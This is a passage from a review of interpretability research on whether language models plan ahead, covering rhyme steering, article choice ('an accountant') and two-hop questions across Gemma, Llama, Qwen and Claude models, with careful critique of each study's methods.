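Given the same first line, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions at any point in the line. The researchers examined the roughly 26,000 features behind "habit" by hand. One group responded to sounds such as "/et/", and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". Features that promote "habit" mattered only at the last word. This resembles the toy calculation for "rabbit", in which cues from sound and meaning add up at the end of the line.

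The method could have missed a stored rhyme sound, though. In Gemma-3-27B, attention heads carry the rhyme to the line break, and an autoencoder trained on MLP outputs doesn't directly capture the output of attention heads. The first condition also requires a particular word, so a feature for a general rhyme sound might not meet it.

Nainani and colleagues also applied the test to MBPP, a set of basic Python programming problems. They took 60 problems that the instruction-tuned model solves and could label 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one problem, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which it did with a sort key ending in "x[1]". A feature that promotes "1" was already active when the model was about to write the comma before this key. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, never wrote "1" and failed the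 problem's tests.

These labels are less convincing than the poem result. Once the model has closed the bracket, there is no place for "1", so any feature that favours the comma would meet the second condition. "1" is also a very common token. The researchers acknowledge that some features met both conditions although only one of their ten most promoted tokens appeared later in the output and the rest seemed unrelated to the task. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, they trace a plan for the "2" in "(n+2)" back to the word "find" in the instructions. That word apparently comes before "tetrahedral number", so the model couldn't have planned the formula at that point.

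The base model, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, but the planning problems may be harder. In some failures, the base model seemed to have the wrong target or two competing ones, so the researchers conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it.

### A replication at a different position

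*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) uses "prolepsis" to mean a model's early, irreversible commitment to an answer. Its first version, from April 2026, reported that the Haiku finding replicated in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

His prompts were four-line poems that stop just before the last word. One ends "She wandered in the dark about, / And found a hidden passage". He suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about", injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn, and measured the probability that "around" would come next. The probability was 45.7% when he injected the feature at the last token of the prompt, and about 5 in 100 million at every other position.

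The graph looks much like the one for Haiku, with a single spike and no effect elsewhere, but Haiku's spike was at the line break, before the rest of the line. In a July 2026 revision, Jacopin explains that the "planning site" he had named was the final prompt token, and that in later experiments the line break had no causal effect in these models. He now claims to have replicated only the finding that a single position has an effect.

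Even a large effect at the final prompt token couldn't have shown planning, because the rhyme comes immediately after that token, leaving no words in between for a plan to shape.

The matching percentages are also misleading. In Gemma, the injected word had its highest probability when Jacopin intervened at the final token in 95 of 136 combinations of poem and injected word, or 70%. An appendix describes this rate as matching Haiku's 70%, but the Haiku figure is the share of poems that ended in the injected word. In Jacopin's experiment, the injected word reached a probability of 0.1 or more in only 9 of the 136 combinations.

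### Six failed methods and a successful one

Jacopin had first tried six other ways to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B, and none made the target word the model's top prediction. In the April version, he concluded that a cross-layer transcoder is needed to observe planning. In the revision, he limits this claim to the six methods he tested.

One method was contrastive steering, which adds the average difference in activity between two rhymes. It failed in all 2,520 attempts, across 120 pairs of rhymes and seven strengths. The same method worked on facts, where adding the difference between France and Germany changed "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39%. Yet Maar and colleagues used essentially the same technique to change the rhyme in 23 models, including Gemma 2 2B.

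Jacopin gives two reasons for his failures. He counted only cases where the target became the single most likely word, which hides large increases in probability. He also injected the new rhyme without suppressing the old one. The second reason doesn't explain why contrastive steering and activation patching failed. Contrastive steering already works against the old rhyme by subtracting its average, and activation patching replaces all the activity at a position.

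The choice of position probably matters more. Jacopin steered at the final prompt token, where attention heads could still read the original rhyme word. Maar and colleagues could steer at the rhyme word, and chose the layer and position that worked best for each pair of rhymes. They also accepted any word with the new rhyme. Both results make sense if small models look up the sound of the first line's last word, because Maar and colleagues changed that sound, while Jacopin tried to override the lookup at the final token.

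In September 2026, Jacopin tried Maar and colleagues' method on three models, using a fixed layer about four fifths of the way through each. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of lines that rhymed fell from 60% to 30%. He says this reproduces their main result, but a fall in rhyming shows only that steering disrupted the original rhyme, not that it produced a new one. Steering at the rhyme word also usually works in lower layers, so a late layer was a poor choice for it.

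### Where an injection has the most leverage

The same September study, a stress test of the Haiku result, tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme across four models. Each combination again had one effective position, the final prompt token in six cases and the token before it in the seventh. The effect was large enough to change the text in only two combinations. The injected word reached a probability of 0.48 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.85 in Llama 3.2 1B, but stayed below 0.01 in the Qwen3 models.

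Jacopin also reanalysed 444 pairs of poem and injected word from his earlier work on Gemma and Llama. Injection had a clear effect at some position in 247 pairs, and in all of them the effect was strongest at the final token. Injection at a line break never raised the word's probability above 3.3 times the background level.

A reviewer of an earlier version objected that the final token might stand out for a trivial reason. Jacopin had picked features whose output directions point towards particular words. Let d be such a direction, s the steering strength, and u the direction that the model uses to score the injected word. Leaving aside a rescaling step, adding s d at the final token after the last layer changes that word's score by

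s (u · d)

This is large because of how he chose d. At an earlier position j, the same addition can reach the next-word prediction only through attention. A head at the final position i that reads it directly passes on

A(i, j) O V (s d)

The attention weight A(i, j) may be small, and the matrices O and V may change the injected vector d so that it no longer favours the word. A position sweep could therefore find the position where an injection has the largest effect, regardless of where the model chooses the word.

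To test this, Jacopin repeated the sweep with ten random features in each of three combinations. The random features raised the probability of their own favourite token at the final position in 10 of 10 cases in Gemma, 9 of 10 in Llama and 6 of 10 in Qwen3-0.6B. In the other cases they had no clear effect anywhere.

So the spike's location is not specific to rhyme features, but its size is, at least in Gemma and Llama, where no random feature gave its top token a probability above 0.003. The effect also depends on what the model has learned. In a copy of Gemma with random weights, the same intervention multiplied the probability of "around" by at most 3.5, compared with about ten million in the trained model.

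This weakens one part of the evidence from Haiku. If most injected features work at only one position, finding a single effective position is not evidence of a plan. But a direct path to the output can't explain why Haiku's spike was at the line break, because injecting "green" should then have worked best at "starving", just before the rhyme.

The two studies' results may differ partly because they injected different kinds of features. Jacopin searched for features that promote a word as the next token, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from completed lines. Neither study shows what effect injecting the other kind would have had.

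A subtler version of the leverage objection is that attention heads in Haiku may attend to line breaks so strongly that almost any noun injected there would tend to appear at the end of the next line. Repeating the Haiku sweep with random features would test this. Without that control, the more persuasive evidence is that "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before any intervention, and that suppressing "rabbit" changed the line.

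### Letting the model write the whole line

Jacopin's first prompts left the models only one word to write, so they had little opportunity to plan. He therefore ended the prompt at the line break after the third line, steered the models at that point and had them write the whole fourth line. He tested four combinations of model and transcoder, collecting 8,640 steered and unsteered lines in total. The table compares unsteered lines with lines written while he suppressed the old rhyme and injected a new word.

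| Model and transcoder | Lines per condition | Steered lines that begin with the injected word | Lines with the new rhyme, unsteered | Lines with the new rhyme, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | 720 | 703 | 21 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | 720 | 366 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 524,000 features | 540 | 470 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16,000 features per layer | 180 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

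In Gemma and Llama, the injected word often appeared immediately, and the rest of the line changed little. For example, the steered line "Around the beach he soon found out" begins with the injected word but still rhymes with "about". The apparent rise from 21 to 38 in the first row comes from lines that contain "around". Among lines without it, the number with the new rhyme fell from 17 to 0. Jacopin added this count after seeing the data, but his original criterion didn't show a convincing effect either.

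The tests in Gemma and Llama would have shown the effect even if it were only a tenth as common as the 70% in Haiku. The Qwen3 result is much weaker evidence that the effect is absent, because the intervention hardly worked: the injected word appeared in only one of 180 steered lines.

However, the features in this experiment tend to make a model write a word immediately, and they did so when the prompt ended at the line break. A feature that represents a planned ending might behave differently, and his search would tend to miss it.

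Jacopin tried to address this by classifying every active feature at the line breaks, not just those he had chosen for steering. Features that promote the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line. In Gemma they made up 0% of active features at line breaks and 0.28% at mid-line positions, and in Llama 1.02% and 2.06%. The check covers one poem per combination, and he still identified features by the words they promote, so it could miss a more abstract plan.

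His activation patching avoids the problem because it needs no transcoder. He used pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each poem, and copied the line break's activity in every layer from one poem to the other. Gemma 2 2B then wrote 1,260 lines, of which 11 had the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without patching. Without patching, the model kept to its original rhyme in only 28% of lines, so even a perfect transfer would have redirected only about 350 lines, which is still far more than 11.

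### Size, missed plans or improvisation

Jacopin offers three explanations for the difference from Haiku. The models may be too small, the transcoders may miss the plan, or the models may improvise their rhymes.

He estimates that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models he tested. Size may play a role, since Hanna and Ameisen find that planning on simpler tasks improves with size in Qwen-3. But among the larger open models, size alone doesn't determine whether the line break controls the rhyme.

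The number of layers alone doesn't explain this either. In the April study, Jacopin suggested that Gemma 2 2B can commit to a rhyme because it has 26 layers, while Llama 3.2 1B, with 16, can only search for rhymes. He now calls this a hypothesis, since the two models also differ in training data and design. Among larger models, Ma and Rui list 80 layers for Llama-3.1-70B, which doesn't rely on the line break, and 62 for Gemma-3-27B, which does.

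Size may matter more because it affects how well a model can rhyme. Gemma 2 2B produced no rhymes when Jacopin gave it a single line, but rhymed 78% of the time when the prompt opened with a rhyming couplet. Storing a rhyme in advance would be of little use to a model that rarely rhymes. Even so, if some of Nainani and colleagues' coding labels are right, Gemma 2 2B can plan when it writes code but improvises when it rhymes, so its size doesn't rule out planning in general.

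Patching didn't find a plan at the line break in Gemma 2 2B either, so it is now much less likely that the transcoders are missing one in that model. Jacopin could run this test only on Gemma, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on the prompts the test required. Ma and Rui's swaps provide some evidence for Llama. In their one-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, a swap at the rhyme word produced the new rhyme in 59% of lines, compared with 2% for a swap at the line break. These swaps can't rule out that a model chooses its rhyme early and stores it at the rhyme word.

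An earlier version of the stress test presented improvisation as a finding, but after criticism from reviewers, Jacopin now calls it an inference from the absence of a plan. Nainani and colleagues found some positive evidence for improvisation in their couplet, where the features promoting "habit" mattered only at the last word. So late lookup seems the best explanation for Gemma 2 2B's rhymes, and probably for Llama 3.2 1B's. The smallest Qwen3 models rhymed too poorly and responded too weakly to steering to support a conclusion.

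Jacopin wants to find the smallest model that reproduces the whole Haiku result, including features for the planned word at the line break. Gemma2 9B comes closest so far, but it seems to store a rhyme sound at the line break rather than a specific word.

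## Are the earlier words chosen to fit the later one?

Late lookup can explain how a model finds a rhyme, but not why "rabbit" seemed to influence the earlier word "like" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because under late lookup the model wouldn't have found "rabbit" yet when it wrote "like". Backward planning is therefore harder to explain with the statistical reading than rhyming is.

Couplets are awkward for this test because many different phrases could lead up to "rabbit". Grammar offers simpler cases. English has "an accountant" but "a therapist", so the right article depends on a noun the model hasn't written yet.

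### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and recorded the next token. The 458 descriptions cover professions and concrete objects, and the correct next word is "a" for 353 of them and "an" for 105. Each prompt began with one completed example because the models didn't perform the task without one.

In a second task, a sentence such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is 1". The 360 items use numbers from 1 to 9. Only 8 of the 36 possible subtractions give 1, so most items need "are".

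All the models did well on the common forms, "a" and "are". They differed on the rarer ones:

| Qwen-3 model | "An" where it is correct | "Is" where it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never | Rarely or never |
| 4B | Sometimes | Just below chance |
| 8B | More often | Always |
| 14B | Over 80% | Always |

The smallest models could do the subtraction and gave the right number whichever verb came before it, even when this produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". Late lookup would cause this kind of error, because the model would write the more common verb and work out the number only when it had to write it. The larger models were more sensitive to agreement. When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models got many more numbers wrong, and after "is" they tended to write "1" whatever the correct answer was.

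### Removing and boosting the planned word

A model could also correctly choose "an" directly from a description of bookkeeping, without representing "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen therefore looked for features that were active at "is" and represented the coming noun. They counted a feature as representing the noun if it promoted that noun or its beginning, or if the noun appeared in five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. In the 14B model's attribution graph, "accountant" features activate other features that promote "an".

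The researchers then set the planned-word features to zero where a model had chosen the right article, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen the wrong one. Where "an" was correct, zeroing made it less likely and boosting made it much more likely. With the same number of randomly chosen active features, zeroing occasionally did harm but boosting didn't help.

Neither intervention did much where the correct article was "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default, which a planned word sometimes has to overcome:

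log odds of "an" over "a" = default + contribution of the planned word

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the default is −2, "accountant" contributes +4 and "therapist" contributes −1. The model then gives "an" a probability of 88% before "accountant" and "a" a probability of 95% before "therapist". Without the planned word, only the default remains, so the model gives "a" 88% and "an" 12% in both cases. The correct article's probability drops from 88% to 12% for "accountant", but only from 95% to 88% for "therapist".

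The "a" examples provide little evidence that models use the coming noun, though they don't show that models ignore it. The case for planning in this task depends on the 105 "an" examples.

Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models. When these models wrongly chose "a", they had far fewer active planned-word features than when they correctly chose "an". They seem to have the mechanism but often don't activate it strongly enough. The 14B model had many such features active in both cases.

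### Does "accountant" simply resemble "an"?

A sceptic could accept all this and still explain it by direct association. If the "accountant" feature has activity z and direction d, and the model scores the two articles with the directions u(an) and u(a), then the feature's direct contribution to the choice is roughly

z d · [u(an) − u(a)]

If d happened to resemble u(an), "accountant" would by itself raise the score of "an". The model would then need only another feature that promotes both articles wherever a noun phrase should start. It could get "an" right without a step that determines which article the noun needs.

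To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all the other features at their original values. A change to "accountant" could still affect the output directly, but not through features that promote "an". Zeroing "accountant" became less harmful, and boosting it now lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Freezing the other features should have made no difference if resemblance were the whole explanation, so most of the original effect must have passed through them.

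They also boosted planned-word features while the models continued children's stories from TinyStories. The planned word often appeared, but seldom after "a" or "an", so these features evidently don't always promote an article when they are active.

This is good evidence against direct resemblance. The link from "accountant" to the features for "an" is still a learned association, but it starts from a word the model hasn't written yet, which is what proponents of planning claim.

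The results are less clear in other languages. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "head" in "four head of cattle". Hanna and Ameisen swapped planned-noun features between ten sentences and got the expected measure word in up to 52% of cases. When they froze the other features, the effect was still about half as large. Direct resemblance between the noun and the measure word may therefore explain a good part of the effect, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

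In Spanish, the models had to choose between "el" and "la". No model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and the interventions had little effect because few planned-word features were active. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that Qwen-3 isn't good enough at Spanish.

### Is "an accountant" one stored phrase?

Another objection is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single item that spans more than one token, so it would write "an" as the first part of that item without planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that this is much less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where they found a similar pattern. Zeroing the features for "1" harmed the choice of "is", and boosting them helped. Freezing other features again weakened these effects, but by less than in the article task.

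"There is 1" is common enough that a model could have stored it, but the model would still have to do a subtraction to choose between "is 1" and "are 3". If it uses the result to choose the phrase, a representation of the later word, the number, has determined the earlier word, the verb. In that case, the stored-phrase and planning accounts are almost the same over such a short distance.

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives stronger evidence that models don't simply memorise which article goes with each noun. In each of three models with one to three billion parameters, Kim and Lee found a direction in the token embeddings (the numbers that represent a token when it enters the model) that separates words beginning with a vowel sound from words beginning with a consonant sound. They trained a classifier only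 on words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana". It still classified nearly all the exceptions correctly, including "hour" and "university", and it classified all 41 correctly in the Llama model.

They then created 500 artificial tokens that statistically resembled real ones, and varied only the sound component. Each token appeared in a Chinese sentence, and the model had to continue an English translation that began "I saw". As the researchers moved the component from consonant to vowel, all three models shifted from "a" towards "an". The tokens had never appeared in training, so the models couldn't have memorised an article for them.

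In this test, though, the noun was already in the prompt, and the model only had to look it up. Kim and Lee therefore also used Wikipedia text, where the model had to anticipate the noun. They trained a linear map to predict the word after a grammatical article from the model's activity just before the article. With activity from late layers, the map's top five predictions included the correct word about 90% of the time. The rate was this high partly because they kept only cases where the model's first choices matched both the article and the following word.

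They used the same map to find the direction in the model's activity before the article that corresponds to the coming word's sound. When they set the activity along that direction to the value typical of the other article, the model switched articles in 84–90% of cases at the most effective layers. They take this as evidence that the model forecasts the noun and uses its sound to choose the article.

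It could also have a simpler explanation. A model about to write "an" will almost certainly write a vowel sound next, so the map may have learned to infer the sound from the article. Changing that direction would then switch the article directly, without a forecast of the noun. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their probe doesn't identify the model's exact computations. The frozen-feature test on Qwen-3 is better evidence on this point, because it separates a direct push towards "an" from an effect that passes through other features.

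The small models in Kim and Lee's study chose "an" correctly much more often than the small Qwen-3 models did, but the tasks were very different. Kim and Lee's models were either given the noun or tested on text they already predicted correctly, while the Qwen-3 models had to infer the noun from a description.

### Articles in answers to questions

Maar and colleagues studied article choice in all 23 of their models. They paired nouns that need different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote questions that suggest one or the other. As in their rhyme experiments, they averaged the model's activity over the questions for each noun, then added the difference between the two averages at a single token, usually the last word of the question.

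When the researchers steered an "elephant" question towards "whale", every model answered "whale" more often, and wrote "a" more often and "an" less often. In questions that strongly suggested one noun, steering towards the other produced that other noun much less often than normal. The researchers think this is because information about the answer is spread over several positions.

The result is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem. Questions about elephants lead to "an" and questions about whales lead to "a", so the difference between their averages may contain the article as well as the noun. Steering could then change the article directly. Once the model had written "a", it might switch to "whale" because "elephant" no longer fit. The model would then be choosing the noun to fit the article, rather than choosing the article to fit a noun it had planned.

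In a small experiment on Gemma3 27B, Maar and colleagues tested whether the choice of verb could explain the number that follows it. In one question, there were 7 keys but 4 were lost, and the answer begins "Now there". Without steering, the model almost always continued correctly with "are 3". Steering it towards "1" at the question mark produced "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1". The verb alone didn't cause the wrong number, so the steering must also have affected the number in some other way.

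This control is well designed, but the effect was rare. On questions whose answer was 3, steering made the model write "is" in only 9.4% of cases and "1" in 9.0%. There were apparently only ten such test questions, so a single question on which steering worked, like the one about the keys, could account for most of the average. When the researchers steered from 1 to 3 instead, the model wrote "are" in 52.8% of cases but never wrote "3". Here, steering seems to have changed the verb without changing the planned number.

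In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little to question answering, where a different head seems more important. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's view that models learn planning separately for each kind of task. If so, a model's success at choosing articles is weak evidence that it also plans its couplets.

### Two tests of the words before a rhyme

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the earlier words in a couplet's second line make its rhyme more likely. After a first line ending in "brick", a model might write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They then gave the model only "And stood for years, enduring every" to complete. Without the first line, the model had no rhyme to look up, so if it still chose an "-ick" word unusually often, the remaining words must have made that rhyme more likely.

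They compared this with how often the model produced the other rhyme sounds in their set. Each sound served both as the intended rhyme and as one of the alternatives, so a sound that is generally common at the end of a line raises both figures.

The intended rhyme appeared more often than this baseline in every model. Steered lines favoured the new rhyme about as much as unsteered lines favoured their own. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "bathed" and "golden" both lead up to "light".

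Hanna and Ameisen changed the Qwen-3 models' rhyme features at the end of the first line, multiplying the original rhyme's features by −3 and a new rhyme's by 7. In the 8B and 14B models, this changed the second line earlier than random sampling did, so the features influenced some of the words before the rhyme.

But steering can change a line without making its earlier words fit the new rhyme better. In Jacopin's small models, steering at the line break often changed the first word of the line and left the old rhyme in place. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the new words made the new rhyme more likely. They removed the last word from the original second line and from the steered one, then had the model finish both while steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in the two cases. The 8B and 14B models produced it slightly more often with the steered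 line, but the difference was too small to show clear backward planning.

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen3 and Llama families, 1B to 32B | Five Qwen-3 models, 0.6B to 14B |
| First line while the model chooses the last word | Removed | Present |
| Steering while the model chooses the last word | None | Towards the new rhyme |
| Comparison | How often other rhyme sounds appear | The original line, under the same steering |
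| Result | The line favours its intended rhyme in every model | The steered line favours the new rhyme no more than the original line does |

### Do the two results conflict?

The two results are compatible because one test measures whether the line makes its rhyme more likely when the model has no other source for it, while the other measures whether the line makes a difference when steering already supplies the rhyme. The difference in models can't fully explain the different results, since Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 8B and 14B.

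In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model could still get the new rhyme from the end of the first line, where the researchers had put it. Qwen-3 normally gets its rhymes this way. A strong signal from the first line could easily hide a modest contribution from words like "bathed" and "golden". The test is good evidence that these models don't need preparation to produce the rhyme, but it could miss preparation that makes the rhyme only slightly more likely.

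Another comparison in Hanna and Ameisen's study is weaker evidence for preparation than it first appears. Without steering, the models produced the original rhyme almost 100% of the time after the original line, but only about 60% of the time after the steered line. The near-100% figure is expected, because the researchers had selected couplets that the models rhymed correctly, and models that always pick their most likely token repeat the same rhyme when given the same text. The researchers also warn that their selection inflates the figure.

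The regeneration test is more sensitive, but it doesn't show why a line's earlier words make its rhyme more likely. A first line that ends in "night" is more likely to be about darkness, and so is the line that follows it. Words about darkness then make "night" or "light" a likely ending. The first line's topic could therefore influence both the middle words and the rhyme, even if the model never represented either rhyme word in advance.

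The steered lines don't fully resolve this objection, because steering at the rhyme word may change the topic as well as the sound. Maar and colleagues reduced this risk by averaging over 85 lines for each rhyme, using 17 different final words with five lines each for some rhymes. But "night", "light" and "bright" are related in meaning as well as sound, so their average could still contain a theme. Ma and Rui's pairs of words with similar meanings but different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear", would be a better basis for a regeneration test.

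It is also unclear how early any preparation begins. The test regenerates only the last word, so the effect could come from the one or two words just before it. In one Gemma3 27B couplet, steering changed the most likely next token after the first word of the second line, "Now". But the probabilities as a whole were still similar at that point, and a change in the most likely word doesn't show that the new word would have helped the rhyme.

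Jacopin criticises the comparison between models on other grounds. The steering vector had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so multiplying each by 1.5 may not have the same effect. This is a reason for caution when ranking models by how well they respond to steering. But part of the difference in length may reflect the scale of each model's normal activity, and the regeneration results for ordinary lines don't involve steering.

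The regeneration test therefore makes it likely that models write lines that lead towards their rhymes, but it doesn't establish that a stored rhyme causes them to do so. The direct test in Qwen-3 found little sign of such an effect.

### Preparing a short phrase

Hanna and Ameisen found a possible exception in a small minority of couplets. Some of the larger models' attribution graphs contain features that promote a particular rhyme word before it is due. A feature for "night", for example, is active before the model writes "in the night". Such features often appear with rhymes that need a few words to lead into them.

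To see what the features do, the researchers boosted them to three, five or seven times their usual activity while the models continued fragments of TinyStories. In one story, without boosting, a girl named Mia saw a cat and started to follow it. With the "night" feature boosted, she "saw a cat in the night". Boosting a "dream" feature often led to phrases such as "recurring dream".

The researchers checked whether each output contained the chosen word, whether it was coherent, and whether the words before the chosen one had changed to suit it. Larger models were more likely to include the word and to adapt the words before it, but even in the 14B model, about 10% of outputs met all three conditions. The researchers judged adaptation by hand. Too much boosting could make a model insert the word where it didn't fit or repeat it over and over.

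The stories show what these features can cause, but not how often models use them this way. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the models prepare for a word by making familiar phrases that end in it more likely. This would count as backward planning under their definition, because a representation of "night" would cause the model to write "in the". It would also rely on the learned word sequences that the statistical reading emphasises.

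## Does the model take two steps or recall an associated answer?

Some answers depend on a word that never appears in the text, unlike a planned rhyme or noun, which eventually does. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" without mentioning Texas.

This question tests whether the model first identifies Texas and then recalls its capital, or goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". Researchers call it a two-hop question because the answer depends on two linked facts. It doesn't test planning, because the model doesn't have to choose earlier words that lead up to "Texas".

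### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how the model produced "Austin". In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while features for "capital" activate a group of features that makes the names of capitals in general more likely. The "Texas" features and this group together promote "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut that doesn't depend on the "Texas" features.

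They then inhibited each group of features in the model itself. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features and those that promote "Austin", but had little effect on the group for capitals in general. Inhibiting "capital" weakened that group and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "Dallas", the model named other state capitals, and when they inhibited the group for capitals, it wrote something that wasn't a capital.

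The model seems to work out the place and the kind of answer along partly separate routes. If it relied on a single stored link from the whole question to "Austin", inhibiting one wouldn't leave the other intact. However, the route through Texas and a direct link from Dallas to Austin would both start at "Dallas", so inhibiting "Dallas" doesn't distinguish between them.

The next experiment changed only the middle step. The researchers first replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", and they noted which features represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model again answered "Sacramento".

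Direct association doesn't easily explain this result, because the prompt still contained "Dallas" and didn't contain "Oakland" or "California". If the "Texas" features had been a by-product that later layers ignored, the model would still have answered "Austin" after they were replaced. A loose association between California and its cities isn't enough to explain the result either, because it could just as easily have produced "Los Angeles". The model must have combined the injected state with the request for a capital.

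The researchers also injected features for places that aren't US states. Some needed a larger injection to change the answer, perhaps because they fit less well into a mechanism the prompt set up for states.

### How much does the shortcut contribute?

The swap shows that the model can use the route through Texas, but it doesn't measure how much that route and the shortcut each normally contribute to the answer.

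Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Austin" gets 3 points from the shortcut and 2 from the "Texas" features. Suppose also that the "California" features would give "Sacramento" 2 points at their natural strength, and that these effects grow in proportion to the features' strength.

| Intervention | Score of "Austin" | Score of "Sacramento" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0 |
| Texas at zero, California at natural strength | 3 | 2 |
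| Texas at zero, California at double strength | 3 | 4 |
| Texas at minus its natural strength, California at natural strength | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 |

The answer changes to "Sacramento" in the last two rows, even though the shortcut supplied most of the original score. A strong enough intervention would make the swap succeed however large the shortcut was. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited features to below zero in their tests and needed larger injections for some places, so any of the lower rows could describe their successful swaps.

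Setting the "Texas" features to exactly zero, without injecting anything, would be a better measurement. In the example, it would lower the score of "Austin" from 5 to 3. But if either route alone is enough to produce "Austin", removing only one would not change the answer, and a researcher who removed each in turn might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

### Spiders, ants and newer models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* extends this kind of test to more questions and to Claude models from 2025. It uses the tool described earlier, which finds a direction in the model's activity for each word in the vocabulary.

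One prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The tool finds "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activity at every position and left the rest unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

An exchange of this kind adds about as much "ant" as there was "spider", so it relies less on the size of the change than an arbitrary injection does. In the example above, it is closest to the row in which "Austin" remains. A successful exchange therefore suggests that the middle step normally has more influence than any shortcut, though repeating the change across positions and layers could still make it stronger than it looks.

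In tests on 50 two-hop prompts, swapping the middle concept for a random one from the same category made the matching new answer the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. We can't infer from the failures how often the models use shortcuts. In a related experiment, swaps mostly failed where the tool had detected the original concept only weakly, so the tool may miss some middle steps.

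The direction for "spider" might contain some of the answer. If it partly pointed towards "8", and the direction for "ant" towards "6", swapping them would change the answer without a second lookup. The researchers checked this in Sonnet 4.5 by swapping either the middle concepts or the answers over different ranges of layers. If the middle concept worked only because it contained the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. The swap of middle concepts took effect about 17% earlier, as a second lookup would require.

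They also tested whether the model can use one concept to answer several questions. Prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak" need different facts about the same country. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the model's activity, the model gave China's capital for the first prompt and the Chinese language for the second. The right new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. These prompts name the country, so they test only the second step, looking up a fact about it. But a stored association between France and Paris can't explain why the same change produces a different answer for each question.

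The interventions so far all put something new into the model, but in another experiment the researchers only removed activity. At each position, they removed the ten strongest word directions over a range of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to write next. When they did this over the widest range, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, hardly changed. If direct links between question and answer had been enough to answer the two-hop questions, accuracy on them should have held up too.

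The comparison is less clear than it sounds, because the damage isn't specific to questions with a middle step. Accuracy also fell a long way on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers. The result on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is more informative. The model lost much less accuracy when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, as we would expect if the written steps replaced some of the internal ones.

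The same study also applies the exchange to a couplet. After "The soldier marched into the night," the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The tool already found "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers exchanged "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight". So a newer Claude model also used a rhyme it hadn't written yet to choose an earlier word. But this is one example, and the researchers made the exchange at every position, so it doesn't show that the model planned the rhyme at the line break. A model that looked up its rhyme only a couple of words early could give the same result.

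### Questions that no text has answered

None of these experiments controls what was in the model's training data. Many people have written that spiders have eight legs, and the capital of Texas is well known. A cleaner approach is to use questions whose answers can't have been in the training data.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes the results of early studies, which used real facts, as mixed. Press and colleagues (2023) found many questions where a model knew both facts but couldn't combine them. Yang and colleagues (2024) found that success varied a lot between subjects. Biran and colleagues (2024) found that models often identified the middle entity, such as Texas in the Dallas question, but that later layers then failed to use it. Yang and colleagues (2025) attributed most, but not all, of the models' success to memorised answers.

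Researchers can try to filter out questions that allow a shortcut, as Biran and colleagues did when they evaluated their models. But Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that such a filter doesn't control which facts appeared together in training. It also isn't practical to search all of a large model's training text for every way of stating an answer.

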